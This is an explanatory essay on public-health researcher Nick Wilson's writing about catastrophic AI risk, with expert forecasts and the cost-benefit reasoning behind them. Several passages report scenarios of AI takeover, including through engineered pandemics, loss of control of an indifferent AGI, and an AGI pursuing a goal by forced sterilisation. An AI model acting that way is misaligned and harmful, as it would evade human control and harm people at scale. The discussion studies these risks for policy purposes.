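# Nick Wilson on catastrophic AI risk as a public-health problem

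## Who Nick Wilson is and what he has written about AI

Nick Wilson is a public-health physician and research professor at the University of Otago, Wellington, in New Zealand. Since 2017 he has argued, mostly with the philosopher Matt Boyd, that governments should prevent and prepare for global catastrophes, including those that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. AI is a small part of what he writes about. He discusses it in a few policy articles and short commentaries, all with co-authors, and readers have to piece together the case that AI catastrophe is a public-health matter from these.

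Public health is the organised effort to prevent disease, injury and early death in whole populations, rather than to treat individual patients. One example is immunising enough people that an infection stops spreading. A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do crippling damage to human wellbeing worldwide, such as a large nuclear war. An existential risk is a possible event that would cause human extinction or permanently end organised civilisation. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, gave "superintelligent artificial intelligence run amok" as one example.

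Governments can try to prevent a catastrophe, for example by taking nuclear weapons off high alert. They can also build resilience, the capacity to survive and recover if prevention fails. New Zealand's farm machinery runs on imported fuel, so a domestic supply of biofuel would help the country keep feeding people after a war.

### A career in prevention

Wilson trained as a doctor, specialised in public health and then moved into university research. By mid-2024 he had more than 450 papers in Medline, a database of medical journals, according to an earlier University of Otago profile. Many of them concern tobacco. He also directed BODE3, a research programme that estimates how much preventive measures, such as a cigarette tax or less salt in processed food, improve health relative to their cost. He takes a similarly quantitative approach in his work with Boyd on the end of civilisation.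 His interest in war is also longstanding. *Nick Wilson*, a biography from the ITC Project, a tobacco-research group, dates from his time as an associate professor and lists disarmament and peace studies alongside smoking and infectious disease.

Boyd has a doctorate in philosophy and runs his own research company, Adapt Research. In June 2017 he, Wilson and three colleagues published a study of whether an island nation should close its border against an extreme pandemic. Boyd and Wilson's first article on AI followed five months later. They kept working on islands. RNZ (2019), the national radio broadcaster, interviewed Wilson about research that found New Zealand, Australia and Iceland could serve as refuges if a pandemic threatened human extinction. When Covid-19 arrived, Wilson wrote reports for the Ministry of Health on border control and the likely toll of the disease.

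Wilson's longer pieces on AI appear in *Policy Quarterly*, a New Zealand policy journal. His shorter commentary appears in the Public Health Expert Briefing, which succeeded an older Otago blog and is published by the Public Health Communication Centre. Wilson co-directs the Centre, and the University of Otago lists him as the Briefing's editor-in-chief, so his commentary there is published under his own editorship. The Centre's *Nick Wilson on Waatea News* records his interviews with two radio stations about what political parties would do about long-term global risks. Boyd's own posts on a company blog and the Effective Altruism Forum are not evidence of what Wilson thinks.

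### Four dangers in 2017, six in 2020

In *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Boyd and Wilson (2017) identified four dangers that they thought New Zealand's main policy documents had not yet spelled out. The first was bias and injustice, because AI systems learn human prejudice from records of human behaviour. New Zealand's government was already using linked personal data to predict which groups would need social assistance. Such predictions can be badly wrong about an individual even when they hold for the group.

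On media manipulation, Boyd and Wilson cited an estimate by the security firm Trend Micro that $200,000 could buy enough fake news and fake social-media activity to bring real demonstrators onto the street over an issue that did not exist. They expected AI to do this more efficiently, with content tailored to each reader. Economic disruption, in the form of mass unemployment and widening inequality, worried them partly because health depends on social and economic conditions. They also feared that people would lose know-how as they came to depend on automated processes for work they had once done themselves.

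Boyd and Wilson's last heading, security and existential risk, covered cyber-attacks on AI systems, autonomous weapons that would be hard to switch off, and several ways in which AI might threaten human survival. Someone could program it to do something devastating, it could pursue a benevolent goal by a destructive method, or it could blunder, for instance by devising a potent pathogen "without knowing it will infect humans". They pointed out that AI would not need a robot body to do any of this, since an internet connection might be enough to interfere with power grids, food supply chains and quarantine systems. But most of the article is about social harm. Existential risk takes up only a few paragraphs, and Boyd and Wilson said they were deliberately avoiding the "theological speculation" of more radical writers.

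By February 2020 they thought officials had begun to deal with some of this, chiefly algorithmic bias and the future of work. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore moved on to larger-scale dangers. They described six for which they could see no adequate policy response:

- Democratic processes could erode. Synthetic text and faked video may not change many minds, but they can cloud an argument until voters no longer agree on what has happened.
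- A working democracy could drift into totalitarianism as companies and states gained the means to watch everyone and even to detect emotions.
- AI could bring violence and conflict. An order to kill worried them less than weapons running amok. In 2010 trading algorithms wiped 9% off the Dow Jones share index in 30 minutes, and they imagined a swarm of armed drones failing in the same sudden way.
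- AI could make other threats worse. AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, pointed towards tools that might help to cause an engineered pandemic. In the nuclear field they feared AI-driven cyber-attacks, and rival states misreading each other's capabilities.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the full range of intellectual tasks, could give one state or organisation an unassailable advantage, or could pursue goals at odds with human wellbeing.
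- There could be dangers nobody had thought of. The catalogue of known failures was already so long that they doubted it was complete.

### Takeover enters in 2025

Wilson is first author on two later commentaries. One, *The need for long-term thinking* (Wilson, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), lists "out-of-control artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, ecological degradation and climate change among the catastrophic and existential risks that short-term policymaking leaves a country unable to handle.

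Wilson, Kerr and Boyd went further in an August 2025 commentary, *New government document on hazards*. It responded to a newly released draft of a long-term insights briefing on natural and other hazards. New Zealand departments must publish such a briefing, a report on future issues prepared independently of ministers, every three years. The three praised the draft but listed four major omissions, with AI first, ahead of nuclear war, volcanic winters and more extreme pandemics. The AI risks they named included robot armies, cyber-attacks and manipulation of the systems that control nuclear weapons. They added that the risks "could plausibly even involve eventual AI-takeover of human societies", by such means as several engineered pandemics at once.

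That is the most alarming claim about AI that Wilson has put his name to, and it is thinly argued. The passage on AI is two short paragraphs long. For the takeover scenario, the authors cite a report from RAND, an American research organisation, and add no reasoning of their own. A commentary of that length can hardly do more, but readers who doubt the scenario have to go to the RAND report for the argument.

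The 2017, 2020 and 2025 texts all discuss engineered disease, but the cause differs each time. In the 2017 text, the machine makes a pathogen by mistake. The 2020 text is mostly concerned with people. Boyd and Wilson imagine five scientists in a laboratory who, with help from machine learning, cause a biological disaster by accident or on purpose. In the 2025 text, the AI uses pandemics to take control. Wilson specializes in infectious disease, which probably helps explain why he keeps returning to this risk, though none of the three texts estimates how likely it is.

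The August 2025 commentary leaves out bias, unemployment and surveillance, and keeps only misinformation from the earlier social concerns. This may not reflect a change of mind, since the commentary responds to a government paper on hazards and its authors say they lacked space for further points. Three months later, Boyd and Wilson (2025) were milder in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*. They counted catastrophic failures of advanced AI among the global catastrophic risks. In a table of worldwide stresses, their entry for AI lists sudden breakdowns in electricity, communications, transport and finance, a loss of human decision-making capacity, and possibly irreversible surveillance or totalitarianism, but not takeover. The article's abstract does not mention AI, and gives large-scale conflict, volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics as the hazards to add to national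 planning.

### How soon, and how pressing

In 2017 Boyd and Wilson wrote that systems more capable than humans at most tasks were "more probable than not within 20–30 years". In 2020 they called AGI "as yet only theoretical" and concerns about it "not particularly pressing now", while giving a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Their tone was less urgent, but their forecast had not changed. Both statements rest on the same survey of experts, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson wanted policymakers only to agree on when to start thinking about AGI and which signals should bring that date forward.

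In 2018 Boyd and Wilson already expected the risk from superintelligent AI to rise over time, and in 2020 they said much the same of AI failures generally. In August 2025 Wilson and colleagues wrote that most of the catastrophes they discussed may be becoming more likely, "particularly AI-related risks". The new element was AI's position at the head of their list, which they supported with a forecasting study in which some expert groups rated AI catastrophes as more likely than other major types. They also cited a call for action backed by more than 350 AI experts. They no longer treated AGI as a separate topic that could wait, and they gave no date for it.

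### Who wrote what

The clearest evidence of how much of this is Wilson's own view is an endnote to the 2018 article, in which he and Boyd divided the credit. Wilson conceived the idea and analysed the data; Boyd searched the literature, wrote the manuscript and supplied philosophical content. Both interpreted the data. However, that article deals with existential risks in general, and the division of labour may have been different for the two AI articles, where Boyd is again first author. Boyd also had the closer working connection with the field. The 2020 article discloses that the AI Forum of New Zealand, an industry-linked body whose report the article discusses at length, had paid Boyd in 2019 to research and write for its publications.

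The 2023 and August 2025 commentaries are therefore the safest guide to what Wilson himself wants to say about AI, though both are brief. His biography in the November 2025 article gives his interests as resilience against catastrophic risks, "particularly severe pandemics and nuclear war", and does not mention AI. A University of Otago press release on a survey of public attitudes to catastrophe includes "rogue artificial intelligence" as an example of an extreme risk, but the remarks it attributes to Wilson are about imported fuel, food, nuclear winter and volcanoes.

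Wilson does not appear to have written a substantial body of AI commentary elsewhere. The University of Otago list of his publications from 2016 to 2026 has no title about AI risk from the old Public Health Expert blog or the *New Zealand Medical Journal*. His papers on global catastrophe in that journal cover food supply in a nuclear winter (2023) and New Zealand's capacity to make key medicines after a catastrophe (2025). The list omits three of the *Policy Quarterly* articles discussed above, so it could also be missing a piece on AI risk. It does include two studies of everyday AI products. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues compared the sexual-health advice that Siri and Google Assistant gave, and in 2018 he and Boyd tested smartphone assistants on advice for people trying to stop smoking.

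## The case for counting AI catastrophe as a public-health matter

Wilson comes closest to stating this case in *Where do the parties stand?*, a commentary on New Zealand's 2023 election. In it, Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues (2023) wrote that public-health researchers and practitioners have a role in setting out how likely and how large catastrophic risks are, encouraging public debate about them, and pressing for institutions to deal with them. They did not explain why this should fall to public health. The argument below is reconstructed from claims in several texts, most of which Wilson wrote with Boyd.

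1. Public health answers for preventing mass loss of life and health, whatever the cause. In 2018 Boyd and Wilson discussed existential risks alongside familiar kinds of prevention such as clean water and tobacco taxes, and in 2017 Boyd and Wilson treated AI-driven inequality as a health concern.
2. AI could cause such a loss. This is the claim of the 2017 and 2020 articles on AI and of the August 2025 commentary on hazards.
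3. Governments neglect harms that are slow or unlikely. Wilson and colleagues argued this in February 2023, and two small studies add some evidence.
4. Public health is used to acting on such harms. The support for this is again the 2018 article.

Conclusion: AI catastrophe belongs in public health's remit.

If public health must prevent mass death from any cause, and AI is a possible cause, then AI catastrophe is a public-health matter. This follows without the claims about neglect and experience, which give public-health people a reason to work on AI themselves rather than leave it to others.

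### How far public health reaches

The phrase "whatever the cause" makes the definition very broad. Wars, recessions and bad housing all kill people, and it is hard to think of a large danger it would exclude. Wilson seems comfortable with this. In the February 2023 commentary on short-term thinking, Wilson and colleagues called for action on a "major public health need" and complained about building on flood-prone land, a tax system that is hard on low earners who don't own houses, and the erosion that washes 192 million tonnes of soil into New Zealand's waterways each year.

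Such a broad view is defensible because many causes of illness lie outside medicine. Boyd and Wilson relied on this point when they raised concerns about unemployment and inequality in the 2017 article, citing the epidemiologist Michael Marmot in support. Job loss is a far better documented route from AI to ill health than a machine takeover. But it adds to the ordinary illness that public health already deals with, and extending the case to catastrophe requires a separate argument.

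Doctors' campaigns against nuclear war are a closer precedent. In *Reducing the risks of Nuclear War* (Zielinski, 2023), medical-journal editors called nuclear war a "major danger to public health" and asked health professionals to alert the public and its leaders to the danger and demand that governments reduce it.

The claim about public health's responsibility is much easier to defend in this form. Public health is entitled to warn about anything that might kill people on a large scale, while others do most of the technical work. Wilson and colleagues described roughly this role in August 2023. The conclusion is also more modest, since a right to speak about AI catastrophe does not put a health ministry in charge of preventing it. Still, Wilson expects the ministry to look ahead. *Current and future generations must flourish* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021), a blog post on pandemics and other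 catastrophic risks, offered ideas for the Ministry of Health's long-term insights briefing.

Wilson relies on other people's work for the claim that AI could cause mass death. In February 2023, Wilson and colleagues cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six and ranked out-of-control AI as the most likely source. They described the figure as extremely uncertain and possibly too low, partly because AI had advanced so quickly since Ord wrote. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent scholarly review, describes three routes to disaster. AI could make warfare more destructive or help a conflict escalate, it could advance dangerous science faster than governments can respond, or people could lose control of an AGI that was indifferent to their survival. These sources are enough to support the claim that AI could cause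 mass death, which is all the argument requires, but showing that AI deserves much of a public-health department's time would take an estimate of how likely that is.

### Statistical lives

If a government raises the tax on tobacco, fewer people will die of lung cancer, but nobody will know which smokers the tax saved. Economists and ethicists call the lives saved in this way statistical lives. In 2018 Boyd and Wilson observed that societies often favour known patients instead, and that intensive-care units spend "heroic amounts of resources on individuals". This preference conflicts with the view that a funding body should generally not put individual rescue ahead of mass prevention.

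Public-health measures such as clean water, sewerage, immunisation and taxes on alcohol and tobacco protect people whom nobody can name. The victims of a future AI catastrophe are anonymous in the same way, so the comparison is appealing, especially to someone like Wilson, who has spent much of his career working on tobacco.

But Boyd and Wilson also explained how preventing existential risks differs from established public-health prevention. Established measures serve a known population, and research has shown roughly how much good they do. With an existential risk, many of the people at stake have not been born, and the threat may never materialise. Researchers can study a tobacco tax by comparing countries that raised it with countries that did not, but they have no equivalent comparison for preventing an AI takeover.

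They also called preventive measures "often thankless investments", because when no disaster comes, it is often unclear whether somebody prevented it or it was never going to happen. That helps explain why politicians underspend on prevention. It also means that a precaution against AI could run for decades without anyone noticing that it was useless. Researchers can usually tell whether a vaccine works by counting infections, but public health's usual ways of checking whether a measure works are little help with a catastrophe that has never occurred. Its experience therefore transfers only in part, mainly its long practice in valuing lives that nobody can identify and in persuading governments to pay to protect them.

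### What governments neglect

Wilson gives his fullest account of short-term thinking in the February 2023 commentary. He and his colleagues wrote that New Zealand had neglected tobacco control for many of the decades since the 1960s, when researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer, and that smoking still killed around 5,000 people a year. They welcomed a 2022 law that would take the nicotine out of tobacco, restrict which shops could sell it and create a smokefree generation. A new government repealed those measures in 2024. They also wrote that drinking-water systems were typically decades out of date, and that an outbreak of waterborne disease in the town of Havelock North had made thousands of people ill and killed several.

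Governments had also ignored expert warnings about gaps in the country's pandemic plans before Covid-19 arrived. The warnings the commentary cites are papers by Boyd, Baker and others in the same circle. They deserve credit for their forecasts, but they also have a stake in the claim that governments ignored the warnings.

These examples show that governments can neglect a danger even when the evidence for it is overwhelming, but not that they are wrong to hesitate over one that experts dispute, as they do with AI. Wilson and colleagues also gave examples of New Zealand planning well ahead, including earthquake building codes, national parks and the elimination of the animal-borne diseases hydatids and brucellosis. Earthquakes and infections had already hurt people there, so politicians knew what they were guarding against. No AI catastrophe has happened, which makes neglect more likely but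 is also partly why sceptics doubt the danger.

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), Boyd and Wilson examined how documents in the United Nations Digital Library discuss threats to human survival. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions of existential risk, and the rest covered all other threats and existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson inferred that the other threats were getting too little attention. They urged member states to seek UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as they already had on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

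The count is suggestive, and Boyd and Wilson offered it as an illustration. Mentions are a poor measure of work, since officials can try to make AI safer without describing it as a threat to human survival. It is also unclear what share of the mentions nuclear war should have had, since thousands of warheads existed in 2020, while Boyd and Wilson still called AGI theoretical that year. And the study predates 2023, when public discussion of AI and extinction grew rapidly.

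For the other study, the party survey, the Public Health Communication Centre asked all five parties in New Zealand's Parliament about five subjects before the 2023 election. Two of the questions concerned catastrophe. The Centre asked whether each party would favour a law like the United States' 2022 Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and mentioned in brackets that it could cover climate change, nuclear war and out-of-control AI. It also asked for policies that would strengthen the country's resilience to "long-term global risks", without naming any of those risks.

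All five parties replied by early July. Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori interests, said it would consider such a law. National and the Greens had no plans for one, and Labour and ACT did not answer the question. No party voiced any concern about AI. ACT said it had no views on nuclear war or out-of-control AI, an answer Wilson and colleagues found "refreshingly transparent". In the Public Health Communication Centre press release *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*, Wilson said the parties did not appear to see global catastrophic risks as a distinct category, and that this left the country vulnerable to "massive harm to human wellbeing and the economy".

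The parties' silence is hard to interpret. Only the Greens mentioned pandemics, yet Labour had just governed the country through Covid-19 and almost certainly cared about the next pandemic. A party that left pandemics out of a short reply could have left AI out for the same reason. The survey raised AI only in a question about a particular American law, which a busy campaign office could answer in one line, as National did. The replies don't show what ministers and officials thought about AI catastrophe. They do show that none of the five parties was campaigning on it in mid-2023, only weeks after leading figures in AI had publicly warned of extinction.

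### What other health professionals say

Some health professionals have argued more directly than Wilson for treating AI as a health threat. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel and colleagues (2023) described three ways the misuse of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could damage health: by helping the powerful control and manipulate people, by making weapons more lethal, and by making human labour increasingly obsolete. They treated self-improving AGI separately, as a possible threat to humanity's existence, and backed calls for a moratorium on developing it. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, described the proposed moratorium more broadly in a press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, saying it would cover AI research until governments regulate it properly.

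Federspiel and colleagues asked the medical community to campaign for safe AI on the basis of the precautionary principle, which calls for acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its probability or mechanism. A precautionary argument does not need known pay-offs, so it avoids the problem that Boyd and Wilson identified in 2018. Wilson's position is milder. In February 2023 Wilson and colleagues asked for "work on assessing the risks of AI", and in 2020 Boyd and Wilson wanted the country to realise AI's potential benefits as well as reduce its risks.

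Richard Armitage, a general practitioner and honorary academic at the University of Nottingham, complained in *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025) that health professionals had given AGI almost no attention. A longer journal article that September, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), proposed a coalition modelled on International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The coalition would study how automation affects mental health, assess AI-assisted biological threats, and explain the dangers of AGI in terms that politicians and the public could understand. One of his examples is an AGI that uses forced sterilisation to pursue its goal of improving maternal health.

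Armitage argues that doctors can add to the work of people who understand AI because they have the public's trust, experience in explaining risks, practice at balancing innovation with safety, and professional networks that cross borders. These are useful in a campaign, but he offers no evidence that people who trust a doctor about vaccines will also trust one about AI. Medical training doesn't help anyone judge whether an AGI would behave as it does in his example. The anti-nuclear physicians had an advantage because they were describing burns, radiation sickness and ruined hospitals, on which they were authorities.

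Health expertise is most useful for AI risks that involve biology. In February 2026, Jay Varma, an American epidemiologist who has led outbreak responses on three continents, considered whether AI will "kill us all". His *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm* discusses safeguards that include vetting the users of biological AI models, keeping dangerous genetic data out of the training of open models, and having a human check orders for synthetic DNA. Public-health specialists can say which pathogens matter most, and they would have to contain an outbreak if the safeguards failed. Wilson often returns to engineered pandemics when he writes about AI, which seems sensible because he has the most to contribute on that part of the subject.

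But Varma's priorities differ from those of Armitage and Federspiel. He considers the probability of extinction low but "not zero", and he still worries more about viruses that spill over from animals than about engineered ones. He is currently most troubled by the effect of companion chatbots on mental health and suicide. He thinks public-health agencies must prepare for rare catastrophes and deal with everyday harms at the same time.

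### The objection from present harms

The medical ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that, in practice, the threat of extinction makes headlines and diverts attention from the damage AI is already doing through biased algorithms, false information, lost creative work and invasions of privacy. They cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They add that many of the loudest warnings come from technology executives, whose companies have a financial interest in how the debate goes.

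Jecker and colleagues direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They say that because there could be so many future people, a longtermist can end up sacrificing the interests of people who are poor or marginalised today. They find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, and they point out that a halt would have its own downsides. AI has already helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin.

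Wilson's texts contain a good reply to most of this. Boyd and Wilson began in 2017 with an article mostly about social harm, and moved on to larger dangers only when they thought officials had taken up some of it. Wilson's case also doesn't depend on people who do not yet exist. In February 2023, Wilson and colleagues suggested that starting with people now alive might be more useful. The median New Zealander was 37 and could expect to live about another 50 years, and a one-year-old might have 100 years left. In 2018, Boyd and Wilson wanted the New Zealand public to help decide how much future lives should count, and insisted that the process establish Māori views.

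The reply does not settle the point about attention. Public money and ministers' time are limited, and Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that all public spending has opportunity costs. They hoped that some measures would bring two benefits, but their example was climate policy, where action against a long-term threat can also reduce flood damage fairly soon. An equivalent for AI takeover is harder to find. Among AI harms generally, misinformation may be the best candidate, since Jecker and colleagues note that conspiracy theories can help infectious diseases spread and make pandemics more likely.

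However, Jecker and colleagues never show that the diversion is happening. They cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom were concerned about near-term problems, such as AI tools entrenching bias in data (58%). That suggests extinction talk had not distracted the scientists. It does not seem to have distracted New Zealand's politicians in 2023 either, judging by their replies to Wilson's survey. The objection is a fair warning about emphasis, and it applies more to Wilson's August 2025 commentary, which leaves out most of the social harms, than to his earlier work. It is a weak reason for keeping AI catastrophe out of public health altogether, which Jecker and colleagues do not ask for. They want people to take extinction risk seriously alongside other concerns, and to work out how the big risks "compare, combine and rank relative to one another".

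## How Wilson and Boyd rank AI against other risks

In 2018 Boyd and Wilson had already proposed a way to make that kind of comparison. They wrote that decisions about a risk would depend on four factors: its potential impact, including whether it could end humanity; its probability; the capacity to reduce it; and the cost of doing so. Health economists assess a vaccine or a cigarette tax in much the same way. But the article gives numbers only for impact and probability, and the probability is an assumption. Those numbers are enough to calculate what removing a risk would be worth, but not to rank AI against nuclear war.

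### The NZ$26 billion sum

Boyd and Wilson measured impact in life-years, each one year lived by one person. They looked 1,000 years ahead and assumed that New Zealand's population would stay at six million from 2040. They also applied a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future life-years count for less than present ones. At 1%, a life-year a century from now counts about 37% as much as one today, and one in 3018 counts for almost nothing.

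On these assumptions, New Zealanders alive in 2018 had 70 million life-years ahead of them, and those not yet born had 515 million. Boyd and Wilson valued each life-year at NZ$45,000, their figure for the country's economic output per person, and supposed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next year:

585 million life-years × NZ$45,000 × 0.001 ≈ NZ$26 billion

They concluded that it would be rational for New Zealand to spend up to NZ$26 billion on eliminating the risk, though it would need to spend far less if other countries shared the cost. That sum was a little under a tenth of the country's annual output at the time.

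Most of the life-years in the total belong to people who do not exist yet, and 12% belong to people now living. (The article gives 14% because it divides the 70 million life-years of living people by the 515 million of future people instead of by the total.) The table below uses the article's life-years to repeat the calculation for living people alone, at a higher discount rate, and for a measure that removes only a tenth of the risk.

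| Whose life-years | Discount rate | Life-years | Value of eliminating a 0.1% risk | Value of removing a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living and unborn | 1% | 585 million | NZ$26.3 billion | NZ$2.6 billion |
| Living and unborn | 3% | 186 million | NZ$8.4 billion | NZ$840 million |
| Living only | 1% | 70 million | NZ$3.2 billion | NZ$320 million |
| Living only | 3% | 53 million | NZ$2.4 billion | NZ$240 million |

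The figures for living people look too low. New Zealand had nearly five million inhabitants in 2018, so 70 million life-years is only about 15 each. But Wilson and colleagues gave the median New Zealander half a century of remaining life, which is worth 39 years after discounting at 1%. Even allowing for older people, the true total is probably at least twice the article's figure, and the ceiling for living people would rise with it.

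The 0.1% is an illustrative figure for existential risk of every kind, not an estimate for AI. Boyd and Wilson thought it might be too low, since some authors put the risk over the whole century at 25% or more, which is nearly 0.3% a year. The economist Charles Jones has since asked how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI, using the response to Covid-19 as a guide to what people will give up to avoid a small chance of death.

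Whatever the probability, the result is the most that a successful measure against AI catastrophe would be worth. It is not evidence that any such measure works. A NZ$2 billion AI safety programme that achieved nothing would waste all of that money, however many life-years were at stake.

### Who counts, and how heavily

The table shows how much depends on whether unborn people count. Boyd and Wilson set out four positions that a society might take. The most generous values every future life-year as much as a present one, whoever lives it. A society could also count unborn people at a discount. Or it could count only people now alive, and either value all their remaining years equally or favour the nearer ones.

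Boyd and Wilson saw some merit in discounting future lives. Few people would condemn a woman who spends $100,000 on an operation for her sister when the same money could save 1,000 starving children, and perhaps duties weaken with distance in time as they do with distance in kinship. Future people may also be much richer and better able to look after themselves. But if duties fade with time, the duty to make amends for slavery or broken treaties should fade too, which would be hard to accept in New Zealand, where claims under an 1840 treaty are still being settled. Boyd and Wilson also saw no good reason to prefer one discount rate over another, because lives do not depreciate as goods do. They cited the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that much of what people do now would lose its point if nobody came after them.

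Since several of these positions are defensible, Boyd and Wilson wanted the public to choose among them. Experts can supply evidence about risks, but they have no special authority on what New Zealanders owe their descendants. Boyd and Wilson suggested interviews, surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori assemblies). They expected that policies demanding sacrifice would fare better if the people affected had discussed them first.

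Which risk comes first could depend on whether the public cares mostly about people already alive. If so, Boyd and Wilson wrote, the period that mattered would be short, "only ten years using a discount rate of 1%", because after that the unborn would account for most of the life-years. A government should then concentrate on whatever was most likely to happen soon, "perhaps nuclear war". Superintelligent AI would rank lower because they expected its risk to grow later.

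The ten-year figure must be a mistake, though. New Zealand has roughly 60,000 births a year, so a decade after the article appeared, only about one resident in ten would have been born since. People alive in 2018 will probably be the majority until the 2060s, and Boyd and Wilson gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, well within that period. Nuclear war could still rank first because it could happen tomorrow, but concern for living people gives much less reason to defer dealing with AI than they supposed.

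### What official risk lists leave out

Many governments rank the hazards facing their country by likelihood and impact in a national risk assessment. In a March 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, which they summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, Boyd and Wilson tested how far such rankings depend on assumptions that most readers never see.

Wilson and Boyd invented six risks, A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths (the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill). They then varied the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3%), the scenario (challenging or worst case), and the decision rule that turns estimates into priorities. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. A danger that grows over decades, as many people expect AI's to, will rank higher over 50 years than over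 one.

Governments often present their results as a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The bands are usually so wide that hazards in neighbouring boxes, or even the same box, can differ enormously. Boyd and Wilson illustrated this with invented risks, three of which clustered in the high-priority corner although risk D had 20 times the expected deaths of risk B. Even in the Swiss and Dutch assessments, the top impact categories roughly match the toll of Covid-19, so a worse pandemic would get the same impact rating. Boyd and Wilson prefer a ranked list with numbers, based on an agreed period, discount rate and type of scenario.

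They also looked at five countries' assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic risks in them. Norway's mentions that a volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees but does not discuss the global effects. By their simple estimates, several existential risks carry more expected deaths than all the usual natural hazards combined, even over a one-year horizon and counting only people alive today. A government would therefore have reason to include these risks even if it did not care about the distant future. They called the omission a "critical process error".

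They do not say in their summary whether AI is among those several risks. An earlier commentary from the Public Health Communication Centre included a call for New Zealand to cover "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, in its security planning. AI's rank in an assessment would depend on how likely a catastrophe is, and Wilson relies on other people's forecasts for that.

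### The forecasts behind AI's high ranking

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at 10%, against 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. The February 2023 commentary by Wilson and colleagues reports his ordering correctly but introduces these as threats to "human survival". Ord's category is wider and covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent dystopia in which billions of people are still alive. His 10% is therefore one scholar's judgement of how likely AI is to destroy that potential, and a poor guide to how many people it might kill. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp complained that journalists keep confusing the two, and Boyd admitted in an online reply that he had done so himself.

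In August 2025 Wilson and colleagues relied instead on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It asked 169 people about several global risks. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the Institute's survey from May and June 2026, which used the same definition but this time asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

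| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts' 12% fits the commentary's remark that "some expert groups" put AI catastrophes first. But the commentary does not mention that the superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe well ahead, at 4% by 2100. They ranked AI first only for extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074% for nuclear war, according to a summary the Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. The AI experts put extinction from AI at 3%. So the tournament supports the claim as worded, but gives weaker support for putting AI first in a list of catastrophes.

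There are reasons to be wary of the experts' numbers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out. But the superforecasters have no track record over such long periods either, and those who stayed to the end of the tournament rarely changed their minds.

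The 2025 RAND report, the commentary's source for its takeover scenario, does not support ranking AI highly. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war concern him more than "AI doom". According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, his team found extinction by AI possible but extremely difficult, with pandemics a more promising route than nuclear war or climate change. This does support the commentary's "could plausibly" and its choice of pandemics as the means.

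The 2026 survey is better evidence for Wilson's position than anything he cited. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. If progress is slow, the share is roughly 30%, still large for a risk that official lists have mostly ignored. The survey also asked about an AI-driven disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is much closer to what national planners usually deal with. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber-attacks.

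Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These figures sound more alarming than they are, because a catastrophe in that study could mean a loss of US$100 billion or a million deaths, far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. The study compares AI risks only with one another, so it can't be used to rank AI above or below nuclear war.

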